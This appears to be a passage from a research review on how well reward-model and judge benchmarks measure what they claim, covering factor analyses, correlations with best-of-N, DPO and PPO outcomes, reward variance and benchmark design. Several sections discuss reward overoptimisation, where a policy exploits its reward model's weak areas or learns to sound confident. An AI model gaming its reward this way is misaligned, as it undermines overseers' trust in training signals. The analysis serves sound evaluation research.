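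With 21 judges and three tests, parallel analysis requires the first eigenvalue to be above about 1.6 and the second to be above 1. They are 2.29 and 0.60, so it keeps one factor, but it doesn't identify what that factor is. Skill at judging, general capability and release date could each produce the same three correlations.

### What factor studies of language models found

One factor usually explains most of the variation in scores on general benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues similarly could not separate reasoning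 from knowledge.

The factor that Kearns linked to model size came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for open-weight models, and explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns then subtracted the part of each score that a scaling law, a curve relating scores to parameter count, predicts. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but not most of it.

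The "structured capabilities" model in Kearns's thesis keeps size as an influence on capabilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. After accounting for complexity, this model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws alone.

Developers of the strongest models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted for release date instead of model size. The main analysis uses scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard. Only the first eigenvalue exceeded its threshold from random data (9.53 against 1.79, compared with 0.91 against 1.57 for the second). In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained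 about half of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark reduced the first factor's share to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so it is unclear from these data how much of the factor is a date trend.

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything the other benchmarks don't. Parallel analysis found only one factor even after the date adjustment, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. But when Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors explained 80.8% of the variance in the hidden scores, compared with 77.1% for a simple average. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods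 based on decision trees.

The two tests disagree partly because parallel analysis has a stricter standard. It keeps a second factor only if that factor is stronger than anything random data would be likely to produce, which is hard to show with 96 configurations. Much weaker structure can improve a prediction. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the improvement isn't specific to the economic benchmarks. For reward models, this means that finding one factor doesn't prove that a judging benchmark adds nothing to a general one.

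Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, modelled that possibility directly, with data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six structures, among them a bifactor model, in which every item depends on a general factor $g$ and on a separate factor $f_k$ for its benchmark:

$$x_{kj} = \lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\,g + \lambda^{(f)}_{kj}\,f_k + e_{kj}$$

Here $x_{kj}$ is a model's response to item $j$ of benchmark $k$. On held-out responses, the bifactor model reached an AUC of 0.95 and the general factor alone reached 0.90. A benchmark can therefore depend heavily on general capability and still measure something else. However, the 4,000 entries hold less information than 4,000 independent ones would, because many are variants of a few base models.

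Safety benchmarks look different. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134 models' answers to eight such benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The paper named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness, a model's tendency to refuse, was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01).

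The evidence for the third factor is weaker. The factor is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are also the only two of the eight that score answers by searching for fixed strings of text. It could therefore partly reflect their shared scoring method. One version of parallel analysis also kept only two factors.

### The same calculation for reward models

All five studies tested models that write answers, not reward models, which score them. The correlations among reward model benchmarks allow a rough calculation of the same kind.

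| Models | Benchmarks | First eigenvalue | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 reward models from one laboratory | RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, both halves of PPE | 3.6 | 72% |
| 24 reward models from many developers | The same five | 2.6 | 53% |
| The same 24 | Those five, JudgeBench and RMB | 3.2 | 46% |

The common factor is stronger among the 14 models from one laboratory than among the 24 outside models, even though the outside models vary far more in size. If model size were the main thing the benchmarks shared, the outside models should have the stronger factor. Something other than size makes some of the 14 better across the benchmarks, perhaps the preference data, the learning rate or the choice of starting model.

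This is weak evidence about general capability, because model size is only one source of capability and both samples are small. The outside models may also have a weaker common factor because some developers tuned them to RewardBench. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these benchmarks just rank reward models by parameter count.

The seven benchmarks may also have a second dimension, which contrasts RMB and the human-preference half of PPE with the two versions of RewardBench. Parallel analysis would discard it, because its eigenvalue is 1.6 and random scores for 24 models on seven tests give a second eigenvalue above about 1.7 in 5% of runs. But with so few models, the analysis could easily miss a real difference between preference and correctness.

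### Predicting a reward model from its base model

A more direct test is whether a language model's general benchmark scores predict how good a reward model it will make. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters into reward models, using the same preference data for all of them and tuning the learning rate for each. It then compared each reward model's RewardBench score with its base model's results on 33 general benchmarks.

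Several of the general benchmarks correlated with RewardBench at 0.8 or higher. The best predictor was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another. The exception was RewardBench's Chat section, where all the models scored between 90% and 95%, so there was little variation to predict. A large part of what RewardBench measures is evidently present before reward model training.

The prediction was much worse at picking out the best models. Ahrabian and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the top $k$ reward models whose base models are also in the top $k$ on a general benchmark. Picking five of the 40 models at random would give an average coverage of 12.5%. They kept only general benchmarks that covered at least two of the top five and seven of the top ten, and coverage near the top was still low. The correlations can be high anyway because the models span a twentyfold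 range of sizes, and much of the correlation comes from separating small models from large ones, while the best reward models probably come from base models of similar strength.

A regression selected two programming tests, a test of toxic language, IFEval and the number of parameters as predictors. Together, they covered the top five to ten models 18% better on average than the best single benchmark did. The programming and toxicity tests match RewardBench's reasoning and safety sections, so the predictions probably relied on specific skills as well as general capability.

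Further training can also change a reward model's score without changing the size or pretraining of its base. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models on the raw Llama 3.1 8B and on versions of it that had been further trained as chat models.

| RewardBench section | Raw Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Hermes 3 | Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 72.9 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.2 |
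| Chat | 93.9 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.3 |
| Chat Hard | 53.7 | 68.2 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Safety | 64.7 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning | 79.1 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 85.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, raised the overall score by 11.3 points. Later alignment steps lowered it by 3% to 5%, although developers add those steps to make chat models better. Compared with the raw model, Hermes 3 gained 19 points on safety but lost 5 on reasoning, and a single general factor can't produce changes in opposite directions.

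The study covers one benchmark and no base model above 10.3 billion parameters. It can't show whether general scores would predict results on RMB or the human-preference half of PPE equally well.

### Judging research proposals

On at least one judging task, stronger models do barely better than guessing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

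Other researchers' scores agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

These results provide little evidence about which models judge proposals better. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models and found a gap of about 19 points between the highest and lowest scores, which is typically what 19 models would show if their preferences were unrelated to the experts'. The order of the models could therefore be almost entirely noise, which wouldn't correlate with general capability or anything else. Fable 5 does show some sign of skill,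 since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

Part of the failure also came from the method. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals were written in answer to the same question. Judges were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models did so anyway. Removing the question from the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right 69% of the time on the other 74 pairs, much closer to the human figure.

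The labels are open to question too. Before discussing the proposals, researchers had 90 minutes to rate about 15 of them, roughly six minutes each, and agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to reach a considered opinion. A model that judged the proposals more carefully than the researchers might disagree with them more often.

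Scores on another test of judgement seem to rise with capability. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) had models choose between two candidate steps in long tasks and, for 11 of them, compared the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. The correlation was about 0.62, inferred from its 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.89. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth on SWE-bench Verified but second at choosing steps. Eleven models are too few to show whether such differences in rank reflect a separate skill.

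### Holding capability fixed

The usual way to test whether two benchmarks share more than general capability is a partial correlation that holds capability fixed. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and $r_{xc}$ and $r_{yc}$ are their correlations with a measure of capability, then

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

JudgeBench and RewardBench correlate at 0.89. If each correlated at 0.80 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability would be (0.89 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.69, and most of the agreement would remain. At 0.90 each, it would fall to 0.42. Capability would explain all of the agreement only if both benchmarks correlated with it at about 0.94, which is high but conceivable given how closely many general benchmarks agree.

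Noise in the capability measure makes this test too lenient. Suppose capability explains the whole 0.89, but researchers measure it with an index whose reliability is 0.80. Each benchmark's correlation with the index would then be about 0.84 instead of 0.94. The partial correlation would be 0.62, which researchers might mistake for evidence of a separate judging skill. They therefore need a reliable index, or a factor model that estimates the measurement error jointly with its other parameters.

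The opposite objection is that the adjustment removes too much. Judging well requires capability, since a model that can't follow a proof will struggle to find the mistake in it. Holding capability fixed could therefore remove much of the skill a judging benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu accepts a similar point about release date, because newer models are better and the date trend includes that progress.

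If capability completely determined how well a model judges, two excellent judging benchmarks might each correlate at 0.90 with capability and at 0.81 with each other. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, would then be zero. That would mean the benchmarks added nothing to a good general test, not that they failed to measure judging. Kearns's approach avoids this problem by treating size as a cause of capability instead of subtracting it, and capability could likewise be one cause of judging skill.

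How much the adjustment matters depends on which models a developer is choosing among. A developer who can use any available model wants the best judge, even if it judges well only because it is more capable. But reward models built on one base model already share most of their capability, so a developer choosing among them needs a benchmark that detects the remaining differences. The 14 models from one laboratory are close to this second case. Among them, RewardBench 2 still correlates at 0.83 with PPE correctness, so differences in model size and pretraining don't fully explain the agreement between the two benchmarks.

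## Whether the scores predict what a reward model does in use

A developer wants a reward model that selects good answers or trains a good policy. A benchmark's criterion validity is the degree to which its scores predict such an outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. How well benchmarks agree with one another doesn't determine how well they predict the outcome. If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.90, and A correlates at 0.60 with the quality of the trained policies, B's correlation with that quality could be anything from 0.19 to 0.89. Two benchmarks that don't correlate with each other at all could each have a correlation of up to 0.71 with the outcome.

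Researchers have tested reward models in three uses: best-of-N selection, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs that a reward model picks, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### Policies that people voted on

Frick and colleagues tested which of PPE's measures predict how much people like the trained policy. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. For the training data, the original Llama model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's top-ranked response became the chosen response, and one from a random place in its ranking became the rejected response. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

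| Reward model | Arena score of the policy it trained | Accuracy on PPE correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (the starting policy) | 1178 | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% |
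| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best trained policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on this chess-style scale means it would win about 56% of votes between them. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that people liked no better than the starting policy, and one of those four was by far the largest in the test.

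Plain accuracy predicted the Arena scores best, and accuracy on human votes predicted them better than accuracy on the correctness pairs did. The strongest correlation was 0.77. PPE also measures how well a reward model reproduces the human ranking of 20 chatbots, but this measure had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues think such rankings are too coarse. Training requires a reward model to judge which of two answers from the same chatbot is better, and a model can learn which chatbots are generally better without being able to do this.

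A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted its performance in use better than its average score did. When Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its low-scoring categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, the correlation between accuracy and performance in use peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

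RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome, partly because of how Frick and colleagues chose the reward models. They picked only high scorers, which left little variation in RewardBench scores. That alone would normally weaken a positive correlation, not reverse it, but with only nine reward models, chance could explain why the correlation was negative.

The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95. It is one of the highest of the 74 correlations in the main results, which cover five measures on five correctness tests and seven measures on seven categories of human votes. If none of the measures were related to the outcome and the correlations were independent of one another, at least one would reach 0.77 by chance about 40% of the time. The real chance is lower because the combinations overlap, but the highest correlation would still probably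 be lower in a new experiment.

A single reward model also has a large effect on the correlation. In the table, accuracy on the correctness pairs has a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the Arena score, but only 0.33 when Athene-RM-70B is excluded.

The human-preference half of PPE has another advantage as a predictor, because its votes come from the same website as the Arena scores it is used to predict. Most of the DPO training prompts also came from that site. Any tastes the site's visitors share, such as a liking for a certain style, would raise the correlation between this half and the Arena scores. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human-preference half fell slightly, while those with the correctness half stayed the same.

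### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection needs no training, so researchers can test many more reward models. Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five responses and scored the picks on outside benchmarks: MixEval, which combines 18 tasks with known answers; Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests; and AdvBench, a safety test. The five responses came from one model in some runs and from five different models in others.

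RMB's rankings correlated positively with these results, and RewardBench's correlated poorly. RMB's lists, in which a reward model must rank the best response above several others, generally predicted the results better than its pairs did. The lists resemble best-of-N selection, so this is consistent with the idea that a test predicts better when its format matches how the reward model is used.

The evidence is thin, however. Zhou and colleagues tested only reward models that output a number, and RMB's leaderboard has eight of them. With so few models, even a rank correlation of 0.70 could arise by chance. Arena-Hard also relies on a judge model, which may share some preferences with GPT-4, the model that labelled RMB.

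Malik and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 113 reward models. The supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Each reward model picked one response per prompt, and the researchers scored these picks as if they were Tulu's only answers. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result across the seven tests. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82 to 0.91.

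Scores on the benchmark's individual sections also predicted results on related tasks. The mathematics score was especially good at predicting how well a reward model picked answers on mathematics and coding tests. The factuality score had the highest correlation with results overall, perhaps because spotting errors helps with most tasks.

The 0.87 figure applies to a fairly weak policy. When Malik and colleagues generated the responses with stronger models, more of the 16 answers were already correct, so the choice between them mattered less, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. A developer with a strong policy has the same problem, because the benchmark may miss most of the remaining differences between the policy's answers.

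The 113 reward models also range from very poor to very good, which raises the correlation. Among the 14 ordinary reward models from Malik and colleagues' laboratory, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results is 0.67.

### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train the same Tulu policy separately with each of 17 of their reward models, and tested each resulting policy on nine benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Three of the 17 reward models had been trained on reversed preferences, and the other 14 fall into three groups.

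| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training data that matches the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with only Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8 and 67.1 | 49.2 and 50.0 | 58.5 and 57.0 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

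The nine matched reward models differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. Once a reward model was modestly accurate, a higher benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct have the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection, yet the policies trained with them were the worst of the 14. The reward model that ranks first on RewardBench 2 improved the starting policy by only 0.4 points, while one of the three reward models trained on reversed preferences improved it by 2.3 despite scoring 41.4 on the benchmark.

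Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, which either descend from different models or were trained on different prompts. The gap remained when they loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The experiment doesn't establish why a mismatch would hurt, and the three reward models with the largest drop all descend from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

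The published results allow a comparison of five benchmarks on both outcomes. The rank correlations below are calculated from those results and exclude the three reward models trained on reversed preferences.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, 14 models | PPO, 14 models | PPO, nine matched models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.67 | −0.72 | −0.33 |
| RewardBench | 0.56 | −0.78 | −0.22 |
| RM-Bench | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.23 |
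| PPE correctness | 0.74 | −0.61 | −0.44 |
| PPE human preference | 0.86 | −0.22 | 0.10 |

All five benchmarks predict best-of-N results fairly well, but none predicts PPO results. PPE human preference is the strongest predictor of best-of-N results, although it agrees least with the other four benchmarks. The gap between its 0.86 and RewardBench 2's 0.67 would arise by chance about one time in five, so it may not be real.

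The negative correlations with PPO come mostly from mixing matched and mismatched reward models, so they don't mean that accuracy harms training. The mismatched models tend to score higher on the benchmarks but train worse policies. Among the nine matched models, the correlations are much closer to zero, and the policies they train are so similar that the order of those policies may be largely random.

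Mixing is only part of the explanation, though. The five mismatched models rank in exactly opposite orders on RewardBench 2 and PPO, which would happen by chance one time in 120. Part of this reversal reflects the two kinds of mismatch, since the models built on Llama score higher and train worse policies than the two trained on Skywork's data. But the order is also reversed within each kind.

The sign of the correlation again depends on which reward models are included. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 when the three trained on reversed preferences are excluded. The benchmark can therefore help a developer identify a broken reward model, but among working ones, higher scores did not predict better policies after PPO.

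### When the two outcomes disagree

Across the 14 reward models, best-of-N and PPO results have a rank correlation of −0.36 with each other. This limits how well any benchmark could predict both. If two outcomes correlate at $r$, the highest correlation that a single score can have with both at once is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

If performance in the two uses correlates at $r = -0.36$, no single benchmark score can correlate above 0.57 with both, even with perfect labels and unlimited items. The two uses would therefore need separate scores.

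The outcomes sometimes agree. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used public reward models for mathematics with two policies. Their published results give a rank correlation between best-of-64 and PPO of 0.87 across ten reward models with a policy built on Mistral 7B, and 0.80 across nine with Llama 3 8B Instruct. At $r = 0.87$, the limit for a single score is 0.97.

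Sampling error alone would almost never produce both −0.36 and 0.87, so the difference probably comes from how the studies were set up. Kim and colleagues' reward models vary far more in quality. With the Mistral policy, the best picked a correct answer on 56.2% of problems and the worst on 26.2%. Differences that large tend to show up in every use, even when the effects of a mismatch would hide smaller ones. The reward model that trained the best Mistral policy with PPO was built on Qwen, so a mismatch doesn't always do harm.

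### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO and similar methods also use their size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out what follows from this. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that a particular policy is likely to give:

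$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt and $y$ a response. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

The first step of the argument is that low variance makes the training signal weak. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, and a higher number makes that response more likely. Training changes the number for response $y$ in proportion to

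$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\bigl(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\bigr)$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad response with equal probability. If one reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the signal for the good response is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the signal is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. Both rank the responses correctly, but the first teaches 40 times as strongly.

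Razin and colleagues prove that a weak initial signal can't quickly grow stronger, because low variance also limits how fast the signal can change. The time needed to raise the policy's average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. The result holds for ordinary language models and for any measure of reward, including the true quality of the responses.

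A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training a policy. A perfectly accurate one may give almost the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, and training will then take arbitrarily long. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly can still train the policy quickly if it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy can learn from one of these models only if it sometimes produces the response that model scores highly. Otherwise, all its responses get the same score, and it learns nothing.

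The proofs of these last two results assume the simple policy with a separate number for each response. They also assume exact calculations, whereas real training uses samples. They show that such reward models can exist, but not that they are common. Razin and colleagues therefore ran experiments, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of true human preference. They trained five reward models on data with different shares of responses from the policy, a version of Pythia 2.8B. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

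| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on responses from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on the existing dataset. It was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. True reward rose more slowly in training with the squeezed version of ArmoRM than with less accurate models. Early in training, a learned reward model raised the true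 reward faster than ArmoRM itself did, but with longer training its advantage faded and the true reward could start to fall.

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlations for accuracy result partly from their design, because they built the squeezed model to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Among the other five models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The proof is stronger evidence for the importance of variance than the correlations are.

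The difference between the last two columns is more relevant to benchmarks. The reward model that had never seen the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on the existing dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. A benchmark uses responses collected in advance, so it could easily rank these reward models in the wrong order for training.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the small RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Its own scores rose fastest during training, but the true reward did not rise faster because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model differed between policies.

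None of this affects best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. DPO on pairs that a reward model picked also uses only the order of the scores. This may be one reason accuracy predicted the outcome in Frick and colleagues' experiment but not in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Nobody has published the reward variances for those runs, so the explanation is untested.

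### Overoptimisation and the design of benchmarks

A policy that learns quickly from a reward model can still learn the wrong thing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, during training, the policy's score from the reward model usually keeps rising, while its quality as people would judge it rises for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Collecting human judgements throughout training would be expensive, so many experiments use a large "gold" reward model instead and train smaller reward models on its preferences.

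Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run, which hides any later decline. Two reward models could look equally good in their results even if one can be used for much longer before training starts to make the policy worse.

Kim and colleagues measured overoptimisation directly for 14 reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They took up to 1,024 answers per problem from a policy and let each reward model pick the best. They then plotted the accuracy of the picks against how far the selection had moved from the policy's usual answers. A second curve $f$ represents selection by the true standard, and $g$ is the curve for the reward model. Their measure is the area between the curves as a share of the area under the first:

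$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

If the reward model's curve lies below the ideal curve and the areas under them are 4 and 10, $\gamma$ is 0.6. A value of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true standard does. With the Mistral policy, values ranged from 0.42 to 0.99.

Kim and colleagues found that $\gamma$ strongly predicts best-of-64 results, which is unsurprising because $\gamma$ is calculated from the same kind of selection and partly from the same problems. $\gamma$ also shares more than 70% of its variance with PPO results, which is more informative.

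Calculating $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that needs fewer and still predicts $\gamma$. They tried 16 ways to build a benchmark from the same problems. The table gives the share of the variance in $\gamma$ that each of seven of these benchmarks explains for the Mistral policy.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | Variance explained |
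|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 18% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 82% |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 41% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | Right answer must beat all nine | 94% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | All right must beat all wrong | 94% |
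| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average of nine pairs | 89% |

RewardBench's mathematics section uses the first design, and RM-Bench uses the fourth. The RewardBench section fails because its right and wrong answers look different. The right answers, written by people, average 219 tokens, about half the length of the machine-written wrong ones. A small reward model built on Pythia 1.4B scored 95.1% on these pairs, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the right answers step by step. Its high score apparently reflected a preference for short answers. The model also ranked last of the 14 in best-of-64 results.

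Kim and colleagues make three recommendations based on the comparison. Right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. Each item should involve several comparisons. The answers should come from many models, because rewriting one answer in different styles adds little variety. When the wrong answers came from a single model, the results also depended heavily on which model it was.

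RewardMATH, an earlier benchmark from the same group, followed similar principles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* reports that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of the optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

Scores that required the right answers to beat every wrong one better predicted best-of-N results, while scores averaged over pairs better predicted PPO results. This makes sense because best-of-N keeps only the top-scored response, so one wrong answer at the top is enough to make the result wrong, while PPO learns from all the responses it samples.

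Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict $\gamma$. Some designs that predicted it almost perfectly explained about 74% of the variance in PPO results, while others explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The warning is sensible, but the evidence is weak because the two figures correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and ten reward models are too few to tell those apart.

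The advice may not fully apply to other subjects. For code, the recommended design predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. For safety, the design's rank correlation with the results was above 0.6 across nine reward models, but the relation between the scores themselves was not significant. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy produced different policies. The method of measuring accuracy significantly affected how well it predicted policy performance.

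A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. If it prefers a correct answer because the answer sounds confident, it gets full credit for accuracy but would teach a policy to sound confident. In *R-Align* (2026), label accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with outcomes, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also checks the reasoning behind the verdict.

### Who tested which benchmark

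Most of the favourable results come from a benchmark's own makers. Frick and colleagues found that PPE predicts human votes, Zhou and colleagues found that RMB predicts best-of-N results, and Kim and colleagues found that their own designs beat the established ones. All three also found that RewardBench predicts poorly. They may be right, since each group set out to fix RewardBench's weaknesses. But a benchmark's makers also choose the reward models, the policy and the outcome used to test it, and each choice can unintentionally favour it.

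PPE has the strongest independent support. In Malik and colleagues' data, its human-preference half predicted best-of-N results at least as well as their own benchmark. They also published the PPO results that their benchmark failed to predict. Frick and colleagues' experiment is less independent than it looks, because four members of the PPE team also helped build the Athene reward models, which were used to train the two most popular policies. The votes were blind, so this overlap could not have affected them directly, but Athene-RM-70B accounts for much of the correlation with the correctness pairs.

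The training experiments are also small. Each uses four to 17 reward models, and every policy has 8 billion parameters or fewer and dates from 2024 or earlier. Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues each used a single starting policy. If the best reward model depends on the policy, as Razin and colleagues argue, a correlation measured with one policy can't establish that a benchmark is valid for another. Only experiments with more policies can show how much the correlation varies between them.

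The outcomes used to test the benchmarks also need checking. The Arena scores appear reliable, since sampling error in the votes accounts for only about 8% of the variance among the nine trained policies. The matched PPO policies have such similar scores that a second run might reorder them completely. Most of the other outcomes are benchmark scores, and a policy that does well on mathematics and coding tests may still be unpleasant or unsafe to use.

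These experiments also provide little evidence about judge models. Zhou and colleagues left them out because their verdicts would have required too much AI feedback, and the PPO and DPO experiments used reward models that output a number. So no comparable experiment has tested whether a judge's high rank on MT-Bench or JudgeBench predicts the quality of the policies it would help train.

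## How to validate a benchmark suite for oversight models

None of the benchmarks described so far comes with a complete validation, and such gaps are common in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 of which reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters.

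A full validation would have seven steps, each with a result that counts as failure.

| Step | Test | Data needed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the construct and the intended use | Outside readers use the definition to decide which items belong | A written definition; items that fit it and items that don't | The readers' chance-corrected agreement is below about 0.67 |
| 2. Cross at least two traits with two methods | Compare correlations between tests of one trait with correlations between tests that share a method | Scores of the same models on every combination | Tests that share only a method agree at least as closely as tests that share only a trait |
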